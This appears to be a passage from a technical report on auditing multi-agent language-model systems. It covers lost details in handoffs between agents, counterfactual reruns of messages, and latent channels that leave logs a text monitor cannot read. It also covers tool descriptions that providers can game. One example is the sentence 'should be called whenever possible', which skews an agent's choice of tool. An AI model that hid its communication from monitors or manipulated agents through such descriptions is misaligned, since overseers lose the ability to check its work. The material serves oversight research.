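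Chu and Shen measure the difference with logarithmic loss. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what happened receives a loss of −log *p*. A 50% forecast always has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a correct 100% forecast has a loss of zero. Reporting probabilities instead of facts therefore increases the loss by 0.69 nats here, and the increase would be the same with more capable agents.

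The general formula is

Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

where Y is the outcome, S is what all the agents know, U is all their private evidence and P is the set of exact probabilities they would report. H, the conditional entropy, is the lowest average loss that any forecaster could achieve with the information listed. If Δ is zero, the reports are sufficient. In the connector example, H is log 2 given the reports and zero given the connector types.

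Chu and Shen then tested language models on a fuller version, in which the delivery also had to meet capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When software forwarded the specifications to a deciding model, that model was right in all 60. The two main models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the message format accounts for the whole difference. In all nine settings of another task, the larger model's measured penalty was within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss. A designer who knows how the pieces of evidence fit together can thus work out in advance whether a format is adequate.

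When a component returns a score, a confidence level or a verdict such as "pass", its message may be accurate and easy to read but still lack the facts that another component needs to combine with its own.

### When the sender does not know what to send

To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a repair manual with a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and gave another agent the code the machine had shown. If the agent with the manual has to write first, it has no information about which entry matters, so the length of its message must grow in proportion to the manual to answer any possible question reliably. If the other agent sends its question first, a manual with 64 entries requires only six bits for the question and one for the reply.

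When messages were limited to 64 tokens, a fixed rule of sending as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100, while asking first led to 100. When the agent with the manual knew the code from the start, both methods led to 100 correct answers.

Models that chose the entries themselves did worse than the fixed rule. The rule sent seven entries and included the needed one in 29 of 100 cases. The two main models, whose instructions suggested at most five entries, sent 2.8 and 4.9 on average and included the needed one in 10 and 19 cases.

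Asking first was unnecessary when the whole manual fit into the message. Software compressed 64 entries into hexadecimal digits, so the message took about 30 tokens including the question, and the larger model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. Sending the whole manual saves an exchange between the agents, but a person reading the trace would find hexadecimal digits much harder to check than a list of entries.

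In tests with longer manuals, the receiver sometimes answered incorrectly even though it had all the information it needed. A table of 1,024 entries fit within 256 tokens, and the receiver got all of it but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When Chu and Shen raised the receiver's reasoning limit from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly from the same messages. Someone who read only the messages would have found nothing wrong in the three failures.

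The receiver's confidence was a poor sign that the information had arrived. The smaller of the two main models sometimes sent an empty message where it should have sent the question, and these messages passed the software's format check. In the lookup tests where agents took turns, all 18 of the smaller model's errors happened when the question never reached the receiver. In 17 of them, the receiver still gave a probability of 0% or 100%.

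Chu and Shen's method of locating such faults could also work elsewhere:

1. List the facts that would be enough to decide the case.
2. Check which of them reached the component that made the decision.
3. Give the same model all the facts and see whether it decides correctly.

If the model succeeds with all the facts but fails with the messages it received, the messages left out something it needed. If it fails even with all the facts, the problem is how it uses them. The list of facts may be incomplete, since a different combination could also be enough to determine the answer.

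The tasks are synthetic, and the models are small by the standards of 2026 (the main two have 9 and 27 billion parameters). Software also copied the chosen facts into the messages, so a sender could omit a fact but not misstate it. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer-service system with a leading model would fail, but the loss in the connector example doesn't depend on the model.

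### Details lost in handoffs

The risk of losing a detail grows with the number of handoffs. If each handoff independently had a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail would survive five handoffs only 59% of the time.

The orchestrator can also fail to pass on a detail, even when the specialist reported it well. In Anthropic's example, a subagent checking a program's security finds a login flaw that matters to another subagent's review of the architecture, but the orchestrator has to make the connection and pass the finding on.

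Length limits can cause omissions too. In the delivery task, Chu and Shen let two agents discuss the case within 64 tokens. The first speaker could use 21 tokens, enough for its three relevant facts, which would have taken 19, but it was advised to send at most two. The temperature requirement was missing from 46 of the smaller model's 60 transcripts and 40 of the larger model's. The smaller model made 10 errors and the larger made 7. A necessary fact was missing in each of these cases, and the models answered all of them correctly when they had the complete facts. With 32 tokens for each agent and no discussion, both models sent enough information to get all 60 cases right. The errors were caused by the two-fact guideline, which was stricter than the token limit.

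Larger models also have trouble pooling scattered facts. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test of 15 models, in which groups with the information divided among their members reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all of it.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) also point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the meaning of a message can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error in any one of them. An overseer who compares each message only with the one before it may approve every step, so comparing the last message with the original source is a better test.

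### Signaling and listening

Researchers faced a similar problem with agents that learn their own signals through trial and error. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signaling*, in which an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, in which a message changes the receiving agent's behavior.

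Researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose an action and a table of payoffs determined the rewards. The agents could also send each other symbols. In some cases an agent's symbols predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. This signaling was a by-product of the task and the design of the network. Most measures in use at the time would have counted it as communication, because they detected only signaling. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, also warns that a receiver may ignore even an informative message.

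Someone reading a trace can easily make the same mistake. Step 4 would pass a test of signaling, because the report "34 days old" depends on the database's reply. But the trace alone does not prove that the orchestrator used the report, even though the orchestrator's next question mentions the order's age.

To measure whether an agent listens to the messages it receives, Lowe and colleagues changed the message, kept everything else the same and compared the agent's actions. They also showed why the comparison has to be made case by case. Suppose one agent always truthfully announces its move and the other always picks the best response. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, the best response to the same announcement changes too. Averaged over many games, the announcements and responses look unrelated, even though the second agent listens every time.

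### Changing a message and running the system again

The same approach works for text messages between language models, as a counterfactual rerun:

1. Choose a message and decide which outcome to compare, such as whether the customer gets the refund.
2. Restore the state of the run just before the receiver read the message. Use the saved tool replies, and disconnect any tool that acts on the world, so that the test does not send a second email.
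3. Run the system several times with the original message, to find out how much the outcome varies by itself.
4. Repeat this with the message deleted, with a message of similar length from another case in its place, and with a corrected message.
5. Compare how often each version leads to each outcome.

Deleting the message shows whether its presence matters, but the receiver may react to its absence, for instance by asking for it again. Replacing it with another message better tests whether the content matters. Correcting the message tests whether a particular error or omission explains the outcome. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies a similar replacement test to messages made of internal numbers, which the next section covers.

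An investigator can also rerun only the receiver, which takes less compute than repeating the whole run and isolates the effect on one component. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) gives a model its own earlier reasoning and answer, which stay fixed, and varies only the incoming message. In the main version of this test, the model is instructed to change its answer only if it finds a concrete error or better evidence. The result depends partly on the instructions, so a test of a working system should keep the instructions that the system uses.

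The choice of test cases also affects the result. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) compares models' answers with and without another agent's message. The messages mostly changed answers when the receiver was unsure. Across seven sets of questions, at most 40% of the changed answers were to questions on which the receiver's uncertainty had been at or below the median, although such questions made up 45% to 73% of the total. A test on easy questions could therefore make a channel look useless when it is essential for hard ones. It is best to include cases in which only the sender has the deciding fact.

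### The test applied to step 4

In the refund case, the specialist could write free text, so the format allowed it to include "reported defective", but it left that fact out. It is harder to tell from the trace whether the orchestrator would have used the fact, but a rerun can show this. The table gives five versions of the report and how to interpret them.

| Report the orchestrator receives | Outcome | Likely interpretation |
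|---|---|---|
| "34 days old" (the original) | Refusal in nearly every run | The original result is repeatable |
| No report | Refusal anyway | The orchestrator is not relying on the report |
| "12 days old", from another order | Refund | The content of the report affects the decision |
| "34 days old, paid by card" | Refusal | Adding a detail does not by itself change the decision |
| "34 days old, reported defective" | Refund | The omission caused the refusal |

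The version about the card tests whether a longer report makes the orchestrator more lenient, whatever the extra words are. If the orchestrator granted the refund only when the report mentioned the defect, length would be an unlikely explanation.

Correcting the report might not change the outcome. The orchestrator could receive "reported defective" and still ask the policy specialist only about an order that is 34 days old. The records specialist's omission could still be part of the problem, because the orchestrator would be making a second omission, and correcting one might have no effect until the other is corrected too. The investigator should then also correct the question in step 5. If that produces a refund, the orchestrator is also failing to pass on the defect.

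In the lookup experiment, the orchestrator requested "the order" from the records specialist before it had established which facts the policy depended on. One possible repair is for the orchestrator to consult the policy specialist first, find that both age and condition matter, and then request both. Alternatively, the records specialist could return the whole database reply, which was only five words long in this case.

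### Removing links to see which ones matter

Some researchers remove whole links between agents instead of changing individual messages. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat a system as a network in which each link delivers one agent's output to another. They block one link, run the system again on the same question and subtract the new score from the original one. A positive difference means the link helped. Because answers to many questions are scored only as right or wrong, they also run each version five times and measure whether the answers become less consistent without the link.

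Repeating this for every link in every new network would take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues used the results from 40 training questions per test set to train a smaller model that predicts which links and agents to keep. The trimmed systems used 20% to 26% fewer tokens across six test sets of math, knowledge and programming questions and four methods of designing the networks. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points, but accuracy fell by up to 2.2 points in 7 of the 24 combinations of method and test set, so a link that seems unnecessary overall may matter for some tasks. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

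This is good evidence that many messages in such systems contribute little, which helps a reviewer decide what to read first. The method is less suited to finding harmful messages. Li and colleagues set all negative differences to zero because they wanted to find links that support good results, so a link that misleads its receiver gets the same score as one that does nothing. An overseer would care much more about the misleading link. Blocking links one at a time can also understate the value of a fact that arrives by two routes, because the fact still arrives by the other route.

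In the refund case, blocking the link from the records specialist would probably show that the link is essential, since the system cannot decide without the order's age. But the test would not show that the report sent over that link was incomplete.

### When agreement adds no evidence

When several components reach the same conclusion, how much an overseer can treat this as confirmation depends on whether they had separate evidence.

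Another of Chu and Shen's tasks allows an exact calculation. A machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. All three agents see an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If the inspection and two of the sensors indicate a fault but the third sensor does not, the agents should report probabilities of 87.5%, 87.5% and 56%. Multiplying the odds as if these reports were independent gives 63 to 1, or 98%, which is too high because it counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds of 3 to 1 removes the extra counts and gives the right answer, 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Across all the possible readings with this inspection, the correction reduced the average loss from 0.638 to 0.398 nats.

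The correction requires knowing exactly what the agents share. Agents that run on the same language model also share its training, and no one knows how to divide that out. Chu and Shen cite work in which even different language models made correlated errors, and agents in a debate gave up correct answers after reading another agent's flawed reasoning.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents that all used Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in 2026. The agents estimated probabilities for 100 questions from a prediction market, without web search. The researchers scored the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better.

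| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Agents work in sequence, each building on the last | 0.153 |
| Agents answer independently and software averages the answers | 0.159 |
| An orchestrator combines reports from specialists | 0.162 |
| Agents criticize each other's answers and revise | 0.170 |
| Agents revise until they nearly agree | 0.181 |

The agents that had to reach agreement did worst. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted this because they expected forced agreement to remove useful differences between the forecasts. But with only 100 questions, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison between the consensus method and the others would take about 400 to 500 questions. The result is weak evidence that consensus makes forecasts worse, but still a reason to be wary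 of it.

By step 7 of the refund case, the orchestrator, the policy specialist and the verifier all support the refusal. If the verifier read only the earlier messages, all three conclusions rest on the same incomplete report, and the verifier's approval adds almost no evidence that the refusal is correct. The approval would be stronger evidence if the verifier read the database's reply directly and recorded its own decision before seeing the orchestrator's.

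## Checking systems whose components exchange internal states instead of text

All the tests so far start from a message that a person can read. In the experimental systems that use latent messages, one model instead passes another the numbers it computed while reading and reasoning, and the system produces text only in its final answer to the user.

### Why designers avoid text

When a language model writes, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and discards the other probabilities. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model solving a math problem writes "9" where the right token was "6". A second model that reads this text gets no sign that "6" was also a candidate.

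Writing text is also slow, because a model produces one token at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small models answering multiple-choice questions together. With text, a question took 1,596 milliseconds on average, and the first model spent 1,312 of them writing an 80-token analysis for the second. With their method, which passes internal states instead of text, a question took 445 milliseconds.

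A further argument concerns capacity. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that a hidden state of *d* numbers combines *d* basic meanings, each of which can be present, absent or reversed. One hidden state then has 3^*d* possible contents, while one token has only as many as there are entries in the vocabulary, V. Matching one hidden state would take about

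*d* log 3 / log V

tokens, or 377 for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The figure depends on the assumption, and it only describes how much a message could hold. In Chu and Shen's terms, it is an argument about sufficiency, not about selection or utilization.

### What three systems send

**CIPHER**, the method of Pham and colleagues, sends averaged word embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters a model. At each position, CIPHER skips the choice of a token and computes

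message vector = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

where p is the probability of each token and e is its embedding. The software feeds this vector back into the model as if it were the next word and repeats the process until the vector is closest to the embedding that marks the end of a text, or until it reaches a length limit. The other models in a debate then receive the whole sequence of vectors. After the last round, the software replaces each vector with the nearest real token to produce a readable answer.

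Debates using CIPHER scored 0.5 to 5.0 percentage points higher than the same debates in text. With LLaMA2-70B, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.0% on arithmetic, but only from 64.8% to 66.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each test had 200 questions, so the GSM8K gain is only two or three questions. CIPHER also requires the models to share a vocabulary.

**LatentMAS**, from Zou and colleagues, sends cached attention values. As a model reads, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look up earlier information. The software stores them in a *cache* so that the model does not have to compute them again. LatentMAS works like this:

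1. The first agent reads the question and its own instructions.
2. The software takes the hidden state from the agent's last layer, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles a word embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this, typically 40 to 80 times, without producing a word.
3. The software copies the keys and values from every layer. They cover the text the agent read as well as the steps it added.
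4. It places them in front of the next agent's own cache, so that agent can attend to them as if it had processed the same material.
5. Only the last agent writes text.

This requires no training, but all the agents must have layers of the same shape. Zou and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 2.8% higher than with text for a chain of agents and 4.6% higher for a group of experts with a summarizer, and that answers came about four times as fast. But with a 4-billion-parameter model in a chain, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.8% to 88.2%.

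In the refund case, LatentMAS would prevent the records specialist from leaving "reported defective" out of a short report. The specialist would instead pass on the cache from everything it had read, including that phrase, though the orchestrator could still ignore the phrase.

**Cache-to-Cache** connects two different models, whose caches are not interchangeable. Both models read the same question. For each layer, a small network takes both caches, translates the first model's information into a form the second can use, and adds the result to the second model's cache. A trained switch turns this transfer on or off for each layer. Fu and colleagues trained only these connecting networks, on 500,000 examples, and left both language models unchanged. They report accuracy about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the models communicate through text, and an average speedup of 2.5 times.

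### What is left in the log

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) states that agents in every deployed system of this kind exchange natural-language text. It cites no survey of products, and a company could have models exchange internal states on its own servers without announcing it. A developer who rents a model through a text interface cannot set up such an exchange, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

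According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), the field has settled on a compromise in which agents exchange latent messages but give final answers and justifications in text, where people need oversight. This division would work poorly in the refund case, because the final email was readable but the mistake was in an intermediate report.

With a latent channel, the log entry for step 4 would contain only arrays of numbers. A reviewer could not compare the specialist's report with the database's reply, and a monitor that reads text would have nothing to inspect. The arrays would still be worth saving for reruns, along with the point where the message entered the receiver and the exact model version, since a cache depends on the model that produced it.

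Comparing a logged message with others whose origin is known is not a reliable substitute for reading it, because numerically similar messages can have very different effects on the receiver. Deng and colleagues replaced the attention keys in a small model with the most similar keys it had produced for other texts. The replacements had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The model answered 66.5% of 200 questions correctly with its original keys and none with the replacements.

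### An audit that replaces the message

An investigator can still change a message that nobody can read. Zhang and Emu did this in July 2026 in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, using LatentMAS with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They intervened after the sender had produced its message and before the receiver got it, and kept everything else about the receiver the same. There were four settings:

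- **No message.** The receiver works alone.
- **A message from another example.** The same sender produces it in the same way and at about the same length, but from a different question in the test set. Zhang and Emu used four of these for each question and averaged the results.
- **A self-generated message.** The receiver produces it from the current question, through the same channel and with the same amount of computation.
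- **The real message.** The sender produces it from the current question.

The difference in accuracy between two settings isolates one possible source of benefit or harm:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Real message and no message | The total effect of the channel |
| Another example's message and no message | The effect of receiving a message that is not about this question |
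| Real message and another example's message | The effect of content specific to this question |
| Real message and self-generated message | The value of having a separate sender |

The first three are connected by simple arithmetic:

(real − none) = (other − none) + (real − other)

The total effect is therefore the sum of a general effect and a content effect. Zhang and Emu tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems), and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The effects below are in percentage points.

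| Test and model | Questions × runs | Total effect | General effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

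In the first row, the channel had two opposing effects that nearly canceled. Over 300 attempts, the receiver got three fewer answers right with the real message than with no message. With a message about another question, it got 18.5 fewer right on average than with no message, so having the right content added 15.5 correct answers. Receiving a message apparently disrupted the receiver, while the right content helped it. Both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. An overseer who looked only at the net difference might conclude that the channel could be ignored, although its content was affecting many answers.

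The same model's 15-point gain on MATH-500, nine questions out of 60, could mislead in a different way. The receiver kept five of those nine when the message was about a different problem, so only four depended on the message's content. Crediting the whole gain to shared reasoning would overstate its effect by more than a factor of two.

On GSM8K, both effects changed direction with the 8B model. A message about another question now helped, and the right content appeared to hurt. This reversal comes from 60 questions run twice, so it may be due to chance. On MATH-500 with the same model, the range of plausible values for the content effect also includes zero. No effect was measured precisely enough to rule out a difference of more than one point, so the small values in the table don't show that an effect is absent.

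Comparing the real message with one the receiver generated for itself helps test whether a second agent was needed at all. On GSM8K with the 4B model, accuracy was 2.00 points lower with the real message than with the self-generated one, a difference that could be chance. The message's content was useful there, but the receiver could perhaps have supplied it alone. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, accuracy was 10.00 points higher with the real message than with the self-generated one (95% interval 2.50 to 20.00). The real message had the same 10-point advantage over no message, so the self-generated message was no better than none, while a message about a different problem raised accuracy by 8.13 points. The sender's instructions or way of working might help regardless of the question, but 10 points is only four questions here.

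Zhang and Emu also measured positive listening, the effect of a message on the receiver's behavior, by how much the probabilities for the receiver's first token changed. Large changes in these probabilities did not reliably accompany changes in accuracy, so an overseer who cares about outcomes has to measure them directly.

### A larger test, and facts only the sender has

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a similar audit of LatentMAS in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions and five runs per setting. On GSM8K, the content effect was +1.52 points for the 4B model and 0.00 for the 8B model (90% interval −0.98 to +0.98). The benefit for the 4B model thus appears to be real but much smaller than 5.17 points, and the apparent harm to the 8B model was probably noise.

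The result also depends on what counts as "no message." On medical exam questions, replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered the 8B model's score by 14.7 points, while substituting a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about. Without the second test, the 14.7-point drop would look like strong evidence of communication.

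The receiver can often answer these questions alone, so Cheng and colleagues created a task in which it could not. The sender read four newly invented pairings of a name and a word, and the receiver had to identify the name that went with a given word. With the real cache, the 8B model was right in all 1,500 attempts. When the sender had read irrelevant pairings instead, it was right 23% to 25% of the time. With a cache from another example, about 64% of its answers matched that other example, so the receiver was using the cache's content even when its answer was wrong.

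The same test found no detectable transfer through the published version of Cache-to-Cache. The receiver answered 114 to 117 of 500 questions correctly with the real message and 104 to 126 with a message from another example. Fu and colleagues trained the system on text given to both models, so it was not trained to pass on facts that only one model had, and Cheng and colleagues do not dispute its reported gains. But if a designer relied on it to carry an order record from one agent to another, the record might not reach the second agent, and the log would not show the failure.

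### Replacing a single fact

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, applied the replacement test to diffusion language models, which start with a text whose words are masked and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. While two such models were still revising, a small trained network compressed the sender's internal state into four lists of 128 numbers and passed them to the receiver.

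The first task required following a chain of facts divided between the agents. In the second, one agent knew which code it needed and the other had the table of codes, so they had to exchange a request and a reply. The third used QASC, a set of science questions that each depend on two facts, and gave each agent one of the facts.

| Task | No message | Another example's message | Real message | Content effect |
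|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 9.3% | 72.9% | +63.6 |
| Request and reply | 9.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | +100.0 |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 46.8% | 80.8% | +34.0 |

On the science questions, the channel raised accuracy by 8.2 points, which is again the sum of two larger, opposing effects: a general effect of −25.8 points and a content effect of +34.0. A wrong message did far more harm than no message, so anyone who can tamper with such a channel can do considerable damage.

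Gazzaev and colleagues also changed one fact in the sender's input and had the sender produce a new message. In the first task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fit the new fact in 72.9%. In the second, it gave the answer that fit the new fact every time. This test is more informative than swapping whole messages because it connects the receiver's decision to a particular fact without translating the numbers in the message.

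There is strong evidence that content crossed between the agents, but the researchers had trained the channel separately for each task to carry the information that task required. For the science questions, part of this training taught the message to preserve the correct answer's label. The results show what a latent channel can do under favorable conditions, but not how much an untrained one would carry.

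### Turning the numbers back into words

Researchers have tried several ways to find out what a latent message means. CIPHER uses the simplest, which is to replace each vector with the nearest real token to produce readable text. But this discards the alternatives that CIPHER was designed to keep. If a vector averages "9" and "6", the text contains only one of them. Pham and colleagues found that CIPHER's advantage came from positions where the model was uncertain, which is also where a single token represents the vector least well.

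In LatentMAS's "debug mode", each agent produces its latent message and also writes a text from the same context, but only the latent message goes to the next agent. Zou and colleagues checked 100 of these texts by hand. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

Finding the same error in an intermediate agent's text and the final answer is useful for debugging, but it is weak evidence that the text translates the latent message. The same model produced both from the same material, so a hard question could cause errors in both even if they had little else in common. In one published failure, a single sentence of the problem gives the price of a doll as that of three action figures and the price of a red car as $4. An intermediate agent's text added the car's price to the doll's,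 and the final agent made the same mistake. The error may have passed through the latent message, or both agents may have misread the same awkward sentence. A better test would be to change the message and check whether the text changes too.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, ask the narrower question of whether a latent message agrees with its sender's public statement. They compress the cache and train a small model to answer fixed questions from it. They then derive the answers implied by the public statement and measure the probability the small model assigns to them. A low average probability raises an alarm. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the method detected 93.1% of messages that the researchers had replaced with others.

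The messages were synthetic, and the false-alarm rate holds only if new messages resemble those used to set the threshold. The compression also discards some differences between caches, so an attacker could alter a message in ways the reader cannot detect. Detection depends just as much on which questions the reader asks. In the refund case, a reader that asked only about the order's age would find "34 days" in both the cache and the public report and raise no alarm.

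A more ambitious approach is to have a model describe internal states freely in English. A natural language autoencoder trains one model to describe an internal state and another to rebuild the state from that description. Developers judge it by how closely the rebuilt state matches the original. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no such score can guarantee a truthful description. Suppose the first model always wrote "late" for "defective" and the second always reversed the swap. The reconstruction would be just as good, but the description would mislead anyone who read it.

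Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions helped a reader choose a true account of a conversation over false ones that differed in one or two details. A score of 0% means the description helped no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% means the reader always chose correctly. A language model that read the descriptions scored 12% for one system and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from. A description like this might correctly indicate that a message concerned a refund but not help a reader decide whether the product was defective. The test used hidden states from single models, and translating whole caches between agents could be easier or harder.

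### What replacing messages cannot find

Suppose the records specialist in the refund case sent a latent message, and replacing it with one from a 12-day-old order changed the decision from a refusal to a refund. The investigator would know that the message's content affected the decision. But the swap would have the same result whether the message carried only the order's age or both the age and the defect, so it would not show where the fault was.

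A more specific test would be to remove "reported defective" from the record, then have the specialist read it again and send a new message. If the system still refused the refund, the defect had no influence on the original decision, either because the message did not carry it or because the orchestrator did not use it. But the investigator must already suspect that the defect matters to run this test. If the specialist had reported in text, someone who had never thought about defects could find the omission by comparing the report with the database's reply.

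## Testing from outside what drives the choice of tool or specialist

The trace of a run records every component the orchestrator called, but not why. When several components could have done the job, an investigator who has only inputs and outputs can test the choice much as they would test a message, by changing one thing and letting the orchestrator choose again.

### Running a selection-rate experiment

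The experiment needs at least two components that could handle the same request. It ends at the call, so no tool has to run.

1. Collect a set of requests, and save the full context the orchestrator had when it chose.
2. Change one feature, such as a component's name, its description, its argument format or the wording of the request. Keep everything else the same.
3. Rotate the list so that each component comes first equally often.
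4. Repeat the runs and count the calls to each component.
5. Compare the selection rates with and without the change.

The count should use actual calls, because a model's yes-or-no answer about whether it needs a tool can differ significantly from what it then does (*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, 2026).

Suppose a shop's orchestrator can look up orders with two equivalent tools, A and B, and calls A in 130 of 200 runs, or 65%. The 95% margin of error is

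1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points. The plausible range, 58.4% to 71.6%, excludes 50%, so the orchestrator probably does prefer A. Splitting the runs by list order could then give these invented figures:

| | Calls to A | Calls to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first in the list (100 runs) | 95 | 5 |
| B first in the list (100 runs) | 35 | 65 |

The orchestrator called whichever tool was listed first in 160 of 200 runs, or 80%, so list order had a larger effect than anything about A itself. If A had been listed first every time, the orchestrator would have called it in about 95% of runs, and a tester might have attributed that to its description.

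The margin assumes the runs are independent. Repeats of one request tend to produce the same call, so 200 runs spread over 20 requests carry less information than single runs of 200 different requests. Comparing two rates also takes more data than estimating one. If a tool's rate was 50% in 200 runs without an edit and 65% in 200 runs with it, the estimated effect would be 15 points, give or take 9.6.

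### Equivalent tools, unequal use

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They formed ten clusters of five services that do the same job, such as weather forecasting. For each cluster, they generated 100 requests that any of its services could answer. Each of seven models handled every request five times, with a different service listed first each time.

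To measure bias, they compared each service's share of the calls, P, with an equal share among the K services:

δ = ½ Σ |P − 1/K|

This is the fraction of calls that would have to move to other services to make their use equal. If one of five services received 60% of the calls and the others 10% each, δ would be 0.4. The maximum for five services is 0.8. The same formula, applied to positions in the list, measures order bias. These are the averages for five of the models:

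| Model | Bias among services | Bias among positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Order mattered most in clusters where no service stood out. These five models also tended to favor the same services, so a developer who switched to another company's model might not see use spread more evenly among them.

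The best predictor of a service's selection rate was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording and the number of parameters had little consistent influence. A linear model with all seven measured features explained less than 40% of the variation in selection rates, and it was fitted to only 50 services.

Direct edits gave better evidence of what caused the selections. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services in each cluster shifted about 34% of Gemini's selections. Changing names had smaller and less consistent effects.

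Some preferences come from training. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model further on 3.5 million tokens saturated with one service's metadata, that service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests for such preferences by removing the tool list and asking the model to name a tool anyway. Six open models gave their most frequent answer in 61% to 78% of samples on average, and tool descriptions cannot explain this because the models were shown none.

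To reduce bias in tool choice, Blankenstein and colleagues have a smaller model list the tools that can handle a request, and ordinary code then picks one at random. Over 99% of the tools the model listed were suitable, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. The method greatly reduced bias, and it makes the final pick easy for an auditor to explain. But it suits only components that really are interchangeable, and the smaller model still judges suitability from the tools' descriptions.

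### Descriptions that nobody checks

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far a provider could exploit this dependence on descriptions. They took test cases that each needed one tool, added a copy of that tool with an edited description, and ran each case with the two tools listed in either order.

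One edit to a tool's description added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one, both for GPT-4.1 and for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Other edits affected only one of the two models. Adding "Developed by Google" increased GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 43% but made no difference to Qwen's.

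The two programs were identical in every test, so the edits could not have made the choice better or worse. In practice, a tool's provider usually writes its description, and the calling protocol does not check that the description is consistent with what the tool does. A provider can praise a poor tool, or change a good one without updating its description. An investigator may therefore correctly conclude that the orchestrator chose a tool because its description matched the request, and still not know whether the tool was suited to the job.

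Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested pairs of tools in which one could not do the job. In one pair, the task was to email 120 people, but one tool could reach only 3 recipients, while the other could reach 500. When the limit was a number like this, adding praise to the inadequate tool's description raised how often GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often GPT-5.4-mini did from 0% to 21%. When the limit was a region or language, neither model chose the inadequate tool. Wang separated numerical limits from regional and language limits after seeing the data, and both models are small, so the exact figures may not carry over to leading models.

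Presenting the limits as separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. A warning in the instructions that some tools came from commercial partners affected only one of five models.

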